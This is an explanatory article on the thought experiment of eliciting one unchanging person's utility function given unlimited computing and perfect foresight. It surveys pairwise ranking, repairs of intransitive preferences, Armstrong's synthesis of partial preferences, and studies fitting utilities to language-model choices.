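# Eliciting a utility function from one unchanging person, given unlimited computing power and perfect foresight

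## The problem and what is assumed away

Eliciting a utility function from one unchanging person is a thought experiment in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to have goals and act on them. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Elicitation means finding out a person's preferences by asking them, watching them or examining them, and the elicitor is whoever or whatever does this. Here the elicitor works under unrealistically favourable conditions, with a single person whose preferences never change, a computer without limits, and exact knowledge of how every possible future would go. The question is whether the elicitor could then write down the person's utility function and, if not, what would prevent it, since lack of time and ignorance of the future are ruled out.

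Several authors working on related problems each made some of the four assumptions, but no founding text states all four together. The authors also did not always mean the same thing by the same assumption.

### What a utility function is, and why anyone would want one

*Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) considers someone with no money who may end up with nothing, $1 million or $3 million, and suggests utilities of 0, 1,000 and 1,500. The first million adds 1,000 and the next two million add only 500, because for many people going from nothing to $1 million matters more than going from $1 million to $3 million. If the person can have any of the three for certain, the size of these steps makes no difference, since utilities of 0, 1 and 2 would lead to the same choice. The steps start to matter when the person has to weigh chances, such as a coin toss for $3 million against a sure $1 million,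 and exact prediction removes those chances.

Each outcome in this problem is a complete future, meaning a full description of how the world goes after a given action, so it includes everything the person cares about. Describing outcomes only by sums of money would get the person's preferences wrong, because they might turn down the $3 million if it came with a ruined friendship.

Someone has to construct a person's utility function, for instance by asking them to choose between many pairs of options, because nobody can look it up directly. The resulting function also covers comparisons the person was never asked to make. An agent acting on the person's behalf works out the complete future that follows from each available action, then takes the action whose future has the highest utility.

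Copying what the person does is not always enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list the cases where it falls short: when a machine has to outperform the people it learns from, when it has to work in new surroundings, and when someone has to be able to interpret it. On the first case, Paul Christiano argues in a post republished in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning that even a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets a machine mimic that person, including their mistakes. To do better by the person's own standards, one needs to know what they were trying to achieve.

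### The four assumptions

Assuming only one person removes the problem of weighing people against each other. A utility function has no natural unit, and Oesterheld (2015) shows in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* why this matters when utilities are added across people. If the function *u* represents someone's preferences, then 2*u* represents them equally well, since doubling every number leaves every comparison unchanged. But in a sum over several people, using 2*u* instead of *u* for one person makes that person count twice as much. With one person there is no sum, so the choice of unit doesn't matter.

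If the person's preferences never change, their early answers stay accurate however long the elicitation takes. Comparing every pair among 1,000 outcomes would take 499,500 questions, or about 173 eight-hour days at ten seconds each. In that time a real person may fall in love or change their mind about money, and their early answers would then reflect different preferences from their later ones.

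There are too many complete futures for any real machine to list or compare. An elicitor with unlimited computing power can go through all of them, and can also consider every possible explanation of the person's behaviour, not just the few that a researcher thought of.

Someone who can predict exactly what each option leads to always gets the outcome they choose. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own 8,000 men and won, because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. crazy88 takes the story from a textbook by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who calls the decision right because it turned out well, but irrational because Carl had no good reason to expect that it would. For a king who knew exactly what would follow from each order, the right decision and the rational one would be the same. The story also shows why it is hard to infer what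 people want from ordinary choices, since an observer can't tell from the order to attack whether Carl wanted a glorious defeat or wanted to win and misjudged the odds.

### Computing and foresight for whom?

Two of the assumptions are ambiguous, and a good deal depends on how one reads them.

Unlimited computing power may belong to the elicitor, while the person stays as forgetful and hasty as people are. Christiano uses the assumption this way. Or it may belong to the person, who would then be like the ideal agent of textbook decision theory, perfectly rational and with infinite computing power. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, illustrates this with two players of unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B. They sit down, draw colours and survey the pieces for a moment. Then, because each can see how the game must end, one of them resigns or offers a draw, which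 the other accepts.

Suppose an elicitor with a perfect chess program watches an ordinary player throw away a won game. The program identifies the losing move, but the elicitor still cannot tell whether the player blundered or was letting a child win. If Mr. A throws away a won game, he did it on purpose, because he does not make mistakes. The second reading therefore removes a difficulty that remains under the first, which is that even a complete record of behaviour does not separate what someone wants from the errors they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this as a theorem. But under the second reading, someone who has thought everything through may no longer want what they wanted at the start, and then it is less clear whose preferences the elicitor has found, or in what sense they never changed.

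Foresight can also belong to the elicitor alone or to both the elicitor and the person. Suppose the person turns left at a fork, and only the elicitor knows that the bridge on that road is down. The turn is not evidence that the person wanted to be stuck at the river. If the person knew about the bridge too, then turning left was a choice of that complete future over the one on the right, and the elicitor can record it as a preference. If only the elicitor has foresight, they can try to share it by describing the futures, but the person still has to understand the descriptions.

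Predicting the world is also different from predicting the person. Some authors assume the elicitor knows the person's policy, which is the full rule for what the person would do after any sequence of observations. This is a lot to know, but it is knowledge of behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the elicitor knows both the policy and the environment perfectly, but the environment moves from one state to the next by chance, so the elicitor knows only the probabilities of future states.

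### Unbounded analysis and the chess program that could never run

The reason to study a case this unrealistic is to find out what a solution would have to do. Studying a problem this way, as if computing power were unlimited, is called unbounded analysis. The standard example is computer chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that seemed to play chess. He correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. Shannon thought Poe's conclusion was correct but his reasoning was poor, and pointed out a different mistake. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, so he inferred from the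 Turk's occasional losses that a human was playing.

Shannon's paper explains how a machine could play chess perfectly. From the current position, the machine lists every legal move, every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on until the game ends. Every game must end, because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White. It then works backwards to the current position, giving each position the best result White can reach from it if it is White's turn, and the worst result for White if it is Black's. White then picks a move that leads to the best result.

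No one will ever run an exhaustive search of chess. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 10³ combinations of a White move and a Black reply. A typical game has 40 such exchanges, which gives (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that calculated one variation per microsecond would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

Yet Shannon based his design for a practical program on the impossible one. The impossible program looks ahead to the end of the game, assumes that the opponent makes the best replies, and works back from the final values. A real program can do the same a few moves deep, using an estimate in place of the final result. Shannon suggested an estimate that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. In his example of the search,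 White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the worst outcomes for White are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. It took several new ideas, and until 1997, for the program Deep Blue to beat the world champion. One of those ideas was a method for skipping branches of the search that can't affect the result, which makes sense only to someone who already has the search in mind.

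### What it means to fail with unlimited resources

Any method that works on a real computer also works on an unlimited one. So if nobody can state a method for the unlimited computer, nobody has one for a real computer either, and faster hardware alone would not provide one.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a research programme on this idea. In the 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares divides open problems into those we know how to solve in principle but not in practice, and those we could not solve even by brute force. Answering questions about pictures is a problem of the first kind if an indestructible box shows the pictures and scores the answers. A big enough computer can try every program up to some length as a model of the box, keep the ones that fit what it has seen, and choose the answers that they predict will score well. His example of the second kind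 is filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. No box scores the results, so the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them if physics turns out to differ from the physics in its original model. Soares says nobody knows how to program even a computer the size of Jupiter to do this. He argues that someone in that position is probably missing a concept and is not ready to write the practical version.

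It seems useful to study how to elicit a person's preferences while assuming unlimited computing power, data and predictive power. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) compares this approach to planning a road trip. The driver of a petrol car can plan a route without thinking about filling stations, because they are everywhere, while the driver of an electric car has to plan around the chargers. Computing power and data keep getting cheaper, so johnswentworth treats them, along with predictive power, like filling stations, and plans around the problems that would stay hard even if all three were unlimited. Christiano thinks that working out what a human wants is one of these problems, and he calls it wide open.

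A problem that is "not yet understood" may have a solution that nobody has found, or it may have no solution. Poe's mistake was about a problem of the first kind, since chess did have a solution, but it would be rash to assume that preferences do too. Christiano suspects that cognitive science, if it got far enough, would be more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it.

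### Objections

It is hard to find mistakes in code that nobody can run. Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, wrote a program for an infinitely powerful computer that derives values from a physical model of human brains, and noted in the comments that such code is hard to test on existing computers. About 42% of the program's procedures had an automated test at the time, generally the easier ones. Oesterheld's formula for total welfare is incomputable, so it is similarly hard to check whether trivial objects with trivial preferences would outweigh everything else in the total.

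One reply is that an author can learn a lot from writing a program without running it. Imagine a chess theorist who writes *G* for "the ideal goodness of a move" and builds an elegant theory around it. The theorist could program the display and the rules of movement, but would have nothing to type for the part that computes *G*. Ku similarly found that components that had looked straightforward needed more philosophy, and these surprises became rarer as the work went on. I think this answers about half of the objection. Writing the program exposes a missing piece, but it won't expose a complete definition that gives appalling answers, which is what worries Oesterheld.

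The letter *G* also points to a way of cheating. If the elicitor had a device that reports what the person really wants, there would be no problem left to solve, so the assumption of unlimited computing power can cover only things that can be computed. One reader of Ku's post suspected a gap of this sort in a step that maps each brain to the values of its rational self, and asked how many scientific breakthroughs the step would take. Ku invited readers to name a function that nobody knows how to compute. The only one Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, and a finite approximation could replace it.

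Another worry is that the results won't carry over to practical methods. An unlimited computer can sort a list by trying every possible order, but practical sorting methods were not derived from this approach. Chess may have been a lucky case. The commenter gjm, writing under Yudkowsky (2021), *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, found the comparison between Poe and Shannon "a bit fishy". There is some basis for this suspicion, since Shannon's full search is enormous but finite and the same paper includes a cut-down version for the machines of the day, whereas some proposals in this field require infinite computing and have no cut-down version.

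The version of the dialogue on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, acknowledges the gap between theory and practice, which was forty-seven years for chess, but argues that people make too much of it. Someone without even the unlimited solution is where Poe was and still has that whole gap to cross. Donald Hobson, commenting on johnswentworth's post, gives a reason to expect practical solutions to bear some resemblance to unlimited ones. Good practical methods tend to approach a tidy ideal as their resources grow, and the ideal is often easier to find first. That seems right as a tendency, though the sorting example shows that the first unlimited solution someone thinks of may not be the useful one.

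In a comment on Soares's post, jacob_cannell argued that assuming unlimited computing power can make the problem look harder than it is. The commenter reasoned that a machine with vast resources extrapolates the world so far into the future that defining sensible values over all the possibilities becomes nearly impossible, whereas a child starts with a small model of the world, and the model and the child's values grow together. Soares answered that one can always leave the extra computing power unused. Another commenter granted this but replied that the assumption can still lead people to focus on the wrong things, such as the search for a single true model of the world, which no limited mind would have.

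John_Maxwell asked johnswentworth a related question about failures that don't appear with existing algorithms and turn up only in the limit, and why they should count among the hard problems. One example was a feared fault in Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. johnswentworth agreed that a fault in one particular unlimited algorithm proves little. He explained that the strategy is to relax the problem by dropping a constraint, solve what remains, and use the answer as a guide to the original. Every solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed one can't be harder. The solver may use unlimited computing and perfect prediction but doesn't have to, so a difficulty that goes away when the solver avoids Solomonoff induction was an easy one.

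This reply works for the elicitor's resources, since the elicitor can decline to use them. It also works for the assumption of a single person with fixed preferences, because a general method would have to handle that simple case too. It does not work when the person being studied has the unlimited thinking or the foresight. A person who has thought without limit is a different subject from one who hasn't, and a method that succeeds with either one might fail with the other.

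### Which author assumes what

Christiano's work and Armstrong and Mindermann's work stay closest to the single person of the thought experiment. Ku and Oesterheld want to define what would be good for everyone, and treat the individual case as a step toward that. Ku's follow-up outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, uses a social welfare function to combine many brains' preferences into one ranking. It also takes as given the ontology, the set of things and properties used to describe the world. Oesterheld works in a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that change state by a fixed rule, and attaches utility functions to physical structures at particular time steps.

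| Work | One person? | Unchanging preferences? | Unlimited computing? | Exact prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Yes | Not stated | Yes, for the elicitor | Of the person's behaviour, through the complete policy |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Yes | Yes, one fixed reward function (the wants attributed to the person, as numbers) | No limit on the elicitor | Of behaviour; the environment is known but partly random |
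| Ku | No, many adult brains | No, values may shift through the person's own reflection | Yes, for the elicitor, who also simulates the reflection | Complete causal model of the world and the brains |
| Oesterheld | No, every structure that ever exists | Not needed, each time step counts separately | Yes, and the definition is incomputable even so | Yes, the toy universe is deterministic |

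## Asking the person to rank complete futures

In the most direct method, the elicitor describes two complete futures, asks the person which one they would rather have, and records the answer. The elicitor then resets the person to exactly the state they were in before the question and asks about another pair.

The reset matters because each question can affect the person's later answers. Someone who has just read about a future in which their sister dies young will read the next one with her in mind. After a few hundred pairs, they will be tired or will try to be consistent with their earlier answers. Resetting the person before each question removes these effects. Nobody can reset a human being, but an elicitor who knows the person's policy does not need to, because the policy already specifies their answer to every question the elicitor could ask.

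It is natural to ask the person to compare two futures at a time, because preferences are comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a preference evaluates one thing relative to another, whereas calling something "good" evaluates it on its own. Most philosophers take the things compared to be propositions, and a complete future amounts to a proposition that specifies everything that happens.

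### From answers to numbers

The answers form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for every pair of futures, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the person likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, the person also likes A at least as much as C.

If the list of futures is finite, the person's ranking is enough to construct a utility function that reproduces all their answers. Let *u*(x) be the number of futures on the list that the person likes no more than x, counting x itself. If the person likes x at least as much as y, then by transitivity every future counted in *u*(y) is also counted in *u*(x), so *u*(x) is at least as high as *u*(y). If they strictly prefer x, then x is counted in *u*(x) but not in *u*(y), so *u*(x) is higher.

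The utilities from this ranking are only ordinal, which means they record the order of the futures but not the size of the gaps between them. The order is enough when foresight is exact, as it was for the sums of money that someone could have for certain. The elicitor would need the size of the gaps only if foresight were inexact, and would then have to find it by asking about lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities.

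With infinitely many futures, a utility function can require a condition beyond completeness and transitivity. Suppose someone cares first about how long they live and uses the amount of music they will hear only to break ties, and both quantities vary continuously. These preferences are complete and transitive, yet no utility function fits them. Each length of life would need its own interval of numbers, from the least music to the most, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more lengths of life than fractions. The elicitor avoids this problem because they have to describe futures in finite texts, which anyone could in principle number. Completeness and transitivity are enough for a numbered list, even an endless one.

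Sorting 1,000 futures takes far fewer questions than the 499,500 needed to compare every pair. The elicitor keeps a ranked list and places each new future by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on. Placing each future takes at most ten questions, and fewer while the list is short, so ranking all 1,000 takes at most 8,977. That cuts the questioning from 173 days to about three.

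But the sorting shortcut assumes that the person's preferences are transitive. An elicitor who has heard A over B and B over C places A above C without asking, and so never finds out if the person would have chosen C over A. With unlimited computing, the elicitor has no reason to take the shortcut and can look up all 499,500 answers and check them for loops. If every pair has a definite winner, any longer loop of preferences contains a loop of three, so checking the 166,167,000 possible triples is enough.

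### Futures too long to read

An exact film of the next fifty years of one life would take fifty years to watch and would show little of the rest of the world. A film of the alternative future would take another fifty years and have the same limitation. To compare them, the person would have to remember the first film after watching the second.

The person therefore sees a summary of each future. A one-page summary might cover their work, health and family but omit that a neighbour went to prison because of evidence the person gave. The omission matters only if the person would care about it, and an elicitor who already knew which details the person cares about would have little left to ask.

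An elicitor with unlimited computing power can write every possible summary of a future and look up the person's answer to each, but the answers may conflict, leaving no single answer to record. Suppose a woman could leave the town where her parents live and take a job by the sea. She says no to an accurate summary that opens with her parents and yes to an accurate one that opens with the sea. If she says yes to 70% of all summaries under ten pages, that percentage depends partly on how many ways the language has to describe parents and the sea, which has nothing to do with what she wants.

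Even the same words can get different answers at different moments. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* explains this with decision field theory, a psychological model that Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In the post's example, option A pays 200 if one event happens and −200 if another does, while option B pays −500 if the first happens and 500 if the second does. A looks better while the person is thinking about the first event, and B looks better once their attention moves to the second. Support for each option builds up as attention shifts, and the person chooses when the support for one option reaches a threshold. Important decisions take longer because the threshold is high. Under time pressure the threshold is low, and the person is more likely to choose whichever option they leaned towards at the start.

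In this model the payoffs never change, so even a person with fixed values can give unstable answers. Exact foresight removes the two uncertain events, but the person's attention can still move between the good and bad parts of one long future. Resetting the person does not help much, because an exact reset makes them repeat whatever answer one state of attention happened to produce.

According to the post, someone could attribute all this to limited computing power and ask what the person would choose if they could weigh everything at once. That would give the unlimited computing power to the person instead of the elicitor, who would then be studying somebody who does not yet exist.

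### Pairs with no answer

A utility function assigns a number to each future, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It therefore cannot represent a person who is unable to compare two futures. Among other criticisms, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both.

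A gap of this kind is easy to mistake for a tie, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose someone has no preference between a life as a surgeon and a life as a cellist. The elicitor then improves the cellist's life slightly, say with a better flat. Someone who had judged the two lives equally good would now prefer the cellist's, so a person who still has no preference had not judged them equal.

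An elicitor who insists on an answer will record a preference even where the person has none. If "I can't say" is an acceptable reply, the result is an incomplete ranking. As long as that ranking is transitive, the elicitor can represent it with several utility functions, and count the person as preferring x to y only when every function gives x a higher value. Two functions are enough for the example. The first gives the cellist 2, the cellist with the better flat 3 and the surgeon 1, and the second gives them 1, 2 and 3. Both rank the cellist with the better flat above the cellist, but the first ranks the surgeon last and the second ranks the surgeon first.

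This accurately records what the person said, but it is not a utility function, and it gives no guidance to an agent who has to choose between the surgeon's life and the cellist's. Averaging the two functions would produce a single ranking, but it would also decide something the person left undecided.

### Going round in a circle

If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function fits, because *u*(A) would have to be larger than itself. Psychologists have argued for decades about how often this really happens.

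The classic experiment is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. A card showed each chance as the shaded part of a disc, without giving the number. From eighteen volunteers, Tversky picked the eight who had leaned towards intransitive choices in a first session, and gave them each of the ten pairs twenty times. He expected them to take the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours, because the discs looked almost alike, and the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends of the range. Most of the eight did this, so their majority choices favoured each gamble over the one with the next smaller prize, but favoured the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one.

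Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than twenty other studies. Their main point is that a person's majority choices can form a circle even if the person never has circular preferences. Suppose a person's ranking varies from day to day, and is A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but the person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A better test is to add up those three frequencies. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences, so the total can't exceed 2 if the person always has a transitive ranking. By this kind of test, much of the data collected to show intransitivity was compatible with transitive preferences.

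This is a good argument about real people, but it is weaker for the person in the thought experiment, because it attributes the circle to a ranking that keeps changing, and we assume this person's preferences never change.

By contrast, *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* finds that a substantial share of the transitivity violations in the two datasets it examines comes from genuinely intransitive preferences. It uses response times as well as choice frequencies to separate real preferences from noise. No model that combines transitive preferences with noisy choices can account for this share of the violations. The two papers don't settle how common true circles are, so the elicitor cannot assume that a given person has none.

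The usual argument for dismissing circular preferences as irrational is that they make a person exploitable. Someone who owns A would pay a little to swap it for C, then pay to swap C for B, and then pay to swap B for A, ending up with what they had at the start and less money. This argument is weaker when the person ranks complete futures, because all three swaps belong to a single future, "pay three times and keep A", and a person who sees that whole future can simply prefer "keep A". Circular preferences are still a problem when the person must choose among A, B and C together, because whichever they get, they will prefer another.

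Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. He argues that the value of a large difference need not equal the sum of the values of the smaller differences that make it up. In Tversky's gambles, for example, four differences in probability, each too small to matter, can combine into one that decides the choice. If Baumann is right, an elicitor who removes every cycle from the person's rankings will sometimes correct preferences that were not mistaken.

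### Repairing the circle

Suppose the elicitor decides to repair the answers anyway. Take four futures. The person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers each of these three to D. The elicitor treats every answer as a request that the winner score 1 more than the loser, and looks for the numbers that come closest to meeting all six requests, measured by the sum of the squared errors:

(*a* − *b* − 1)² + (*b* − *c* − 1)² + (*c* − *a* − 1)² + (*a* − *d* − 1)² + (*b* − *d* − 1)² + (*c* − *d* − 1)²

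With D set at 0, the best fit is A = B = C = 1. This fit matches the three answers about D exactly. Each of the three answers in the circle implies a gap of 1, but the fitted gap is 0, so each has an error of 1. If all four futures had the same score, the total error would be 6, so the fit explains half of the error and leaves 3 unexplained.

An agent using these numbers could toss a coin between A and B, although the person said they preferred A. The person only said which future they preferred in each pair, so the elicitor also had to choose the margin of 1, and a different choice can change the ranking. If the preference for A over B counts as 3 and the other five as 1, the best fit is A = 1.5, C = 1, B = 0.5 and D = 0, which puts C above B even though the person prefers B to C.

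Another repair treats each answer as a noisy reading of a hidden utility, and sets the probability of choosing x over y at 1/(1 + e^−(*u*(x) − *u*(y))). The elicitor then looks for the utilities that make the actual answers most likely. A, B and C tie again, but the elicitor has to limit how low D's utility can go, because lowering it always makes the three answers about D slightly more likely. A neural network can do the fitting, and can also assign utilities to futures outside the questions by their similarity to futures within them. On a small artificial list, a network of this type recovered the right order even when one answer in ten was random, and it gave similar utilities to the options that formed a loop. Treating inconsistent answers as noise seems reasonable when they come from slips of attention, but it mislabels a real preference if the person does prefer C to A.

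*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* draws the options as points and the answers as arrows between them, and looks for the smallest number of changes that makes the arrows consistent. In the example, reversing any one of the loop's three arrows is enough, and keeps five of the six answers. Depending on which arrow the elicitor reverses, the ranking is A, B, C, D or B, C, A, D or C, A, B, D, and nothing in the answers favours one of these over the others. Finding the smallest repair for a long list is impractical on real computers, but unlimited computing solves that part of the problem.

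*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) proposes a more cautious rule. It keeps a preference for x over y only if two conditions hold for every third option: if the person likes it at least as much as x, they must also like it at least as much as y, and if they like it no more than y, they must also like it no more than x. The preference for A over B fails because the person likes C at least as much as A but less than B. The other two preferences in the circle fail for the same reason, while the preferences for A, B and C over D survive. Least squares ranks A, B and C as equally good, but Nishimura's rule leaves them unranked relative to each other, which is closer to what the person said but brings back the gaps of the previous problem.

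Michael Aird, working from ideas by Justin Shovelain, proposes a version for continuous quantities. On a map with wealth along one side and security along the other, an arrow at each point shows which direction the person would like to move and how strongly. If the arrows fit together, they all point uphill on some landscape, and the height of the land is the person's utility. In Aird's example, Alice prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so her arrows don't fit together. When Aird plots the cars by weight and sportiness, the arrows go in a circle. The method would split the arrows into a part that points uphill and a part that only goes round, then discard the second part. Physicists have a theorem for splitting flows like this, though Aird had not yet carried out the procedure for preferences.

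The method is least squares again, since a comment under the post describes the task as finding the landscape whose slopes come closest to the arrows. Applied to the four futures, it splits the answers into a flow of strength 1 around A, B and C and a slope of 1 from D up to each of them. It keeps the slope and discards the flow, which is the person's circle. The map also predicts Alice's preferences about cars she has never seen. One sketch suggests that she would want to move from a car of 2,000 pounds and middling sportiness to something heavier and sportier. But a car can have the ideal weight and sportiness and still be unsafe, so a map for complete futures would need an axis for everything the person cares about.

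Another commenter asked whether anyone should remove the swirl at all. If the points on the map are states of the world, there is nothing wrong with wanting to go round in a circle, as people do when they want spring after winter and winter after autumn. If the points are whole histories, the commenter agreed that circular preferences are inconsistent. Complete futures are whole histories, so the seasons example doesn't justify circular preferences among them. It does show that some apparent circles will disappear once the elicitor asks about complete futures instead of states.

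### Building the ranking out of small preferences

All these repairs start from answers about complete futures, which are too long for the person to read. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem on behaviour and preferences, starts instead from partial preferences. Each compares a few situations in one respect and ignores everything else, as in "I would rather be rich than poor". He explained his plan in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The elicitor finds these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long question may create the preference it was meant to reveal. Each preference has a weight that records how strongly the person holds it.

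The weighted preferences then have to be combined into one utility function, and simple addition does not work. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives the example of a person who prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with the same weight. If each comparison adds half a point to the preferred future's score and subtracts half a point from the other's, A scores 1 from two wins, and B scores 1 from three wins and a loss. They tie even though the person prefers A to B. If the person also preferred B to some future F, B would score higher than A.

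Armstrong uses a weighted form of least squares. Each partial preference has a target gap equal to its weight, and the weight also determines how much the preference counts when targets conflict. In the example this gives A = 2/3, B = 0, C = −2/3 and D = E = −1. The gap between A and C is 4/3, which falls between the target of 1 from the direct comparison and the total of 2 from the two steps through B.

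*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the rule to a robot that sorts red cubes, or "rubes", and blue eggs, or "bleggs", as they come past on a conveyor belt. The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to a rube in the blegg bin, with weight 20. It prefers the rube bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the blegg bin with weight 12. Let the right bin be worth *x*, the floor 0 and the wrong bin −*x*. The first preference wants 2*x* to be 20 and the other two want *x* to be 12, so the elicitor minimises

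20(20 − 2*x*)² + 12(12 − *x*)² + 12(12 − *x*)²

and finds *x* ≈ 10.46. The robot cares a little less about bleggs, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the same calculation gives 8.60.

The robot dislikes seeing an object move one step further along the belt, with weight 1, but has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor. No chain of comparisons links these two groups of situations, so their relative values are undetermined. Armstrong's convention gives every such group the same average. The values for a blegg on the belt then run from 2 at the start to −2 when it leaves the room, whereas common sense suggests 0 to −4. The convention also makes a blegg at the start of the belt better than one on the floor, although the robot has no such preference. Armstrong concedes that these values look very odd.

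The convention is sensitive to how finely the elicitor describes things. Suppose the only preferences are A over C and B over D, each with weight 1. Giving each pair an average of 0 puts both A and B at 1/2. Now split C into two versions that differ by a speck of dust, both 1 below A. To keep that group's average at 0, A has to rise to 2/3, which puts it above B even though the person has said nothing new about either. According to a comment on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, trivial copies could even reverse the order of two worlds under Armstrong's earlier method, so the level of detail has to be roughly the same everywhere. Ranking complete futures has the same problem, because the number of near-copies of each future depends on physics and not on the person's wishes.

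The robot also has two meta-preferences, which are preferences about its own preferences. One is that it should treat rubes and bleggs alike, with weight 1, and the other is that only preferences about bins should matter, with weight 2. Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences, and the fit then determines the final numbers. The second meta-preference removes every preference about the belt, because those have weights of only 2 and 1. The first moves each remaining weight by 1 towards equality, to 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs. Fitting again gives about 9.84 and 9.22, which are closer than before but still unequal because the preference for equal treatment has a weight of only 1.

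The robot may also have views about the method. In the post's example, it wants a preference to be trusted less if the preference's weight varies with the phrasing of the question. The synthesis has to balance this wish against its standard procedure, so the procedure needs a weight too. The robot cannot supply that weight, so the elicitor has to choose it.

The answer can also depend on when the elicitor asks. Suppose there are two robots in the room. Before they start, the first says it values the other's successes as much as its own. Halfway through, when it is behind, it says it wants to catch up first. Its preferences may not have changed, since they could always have depended on the score. If the robot has a meta-preference about which answer should count, the synthesis can follow it. Otherwise, the elicitor needs a default.

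When a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as a rube with a smaller reward, or put it in one of the spare bins between the other two. All three options extend the robot's preferences consistently but lead to different actions. The post leaves the choice to the learning algorithm, to a default or to the robot's meta-preferences.

A person may be unable to rank complete futures because they can't tell which ones contain what they value. One reader of Armstrong's plan raised this problem about the step that extends partial preferences to cover every possible universe, which Armstrong had thought standard machine learning could handle. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. This seemed to the reader a very hard philosophical problem that an algorithm couldn't solve by grouping similar cases together.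 Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, in which the elicitor works out what the person's concepts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do this yet. He also wondered whether partial preferences need to cover every universe before the elicitor combines them.

The reply locates the problem better but does not reduce it. With exact foresight, the elicitor knows where every particle in a future will be, but not which arrangements of particles the person would count as a happy mind, and the person may not know either. Armstrong regards the final utility function as something the elicitor constructs, with some arbitrary choices, rather than discovers. He also expects that most people would reject a machine's account of what they really prefer, partly because it came from a machine.

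### Asking a subject that researchers can reset

Language models suit this procedure better than people do. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, every new conversation can start from the same state, and a researcher can repeat a question a thousand times without fatigue affecting the answers.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed them to various language models in pairs and made the models choose. They asked about each pair in both orders and more than once, because the answers varied. Then they represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean *μ* and spread *σ*, and fitted these curves to the choices. The probability of choosing x over y depends on the difference between the two means divided by the combined spread, (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²). The fitted utilities predicted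 the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones, and the larger models had fewer circular preferences.

So pairwise questions can produce a coherent utility function, at least for some subjects and short descriptions. But the design guarantees part of the coherence. Because the model must choose one option from each pair, its answers cannot show that it has no ranking between two outcomes. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, asking in both orders gives an even split, which the fit treats as a tie. The outcomes were also only about a sentence long, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could compare complete futures.

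*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) casts doubt on how stable such answers are. It examined surveys of the cultural values of leading language models and found that the results shifted considerably with question format, so small changes in method could lead to different conclusions. A low number of circular preferences does not rule this out, because a model can give perfectly transitive answers in two formats and still rank the options differently in each.

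## Inferring values from a complete record of behaviour

Answers to questions are a small part of what a person does, so an elicitor could try to infer what the person wants from everything they do, including the jobs they choose and the promises they break. Christiano calls a very favourable version of this problem the easy goal inference problem. The elicitor has no algorithmic limits and has the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

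The answer only has to approximate the person's values, and it doesn't have to be a utility function. The table also covers far more than one life, including what the person would do after winning a lottery or after forty years in a monastery. Christiano still expects the problem to be very hard, even for a human who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

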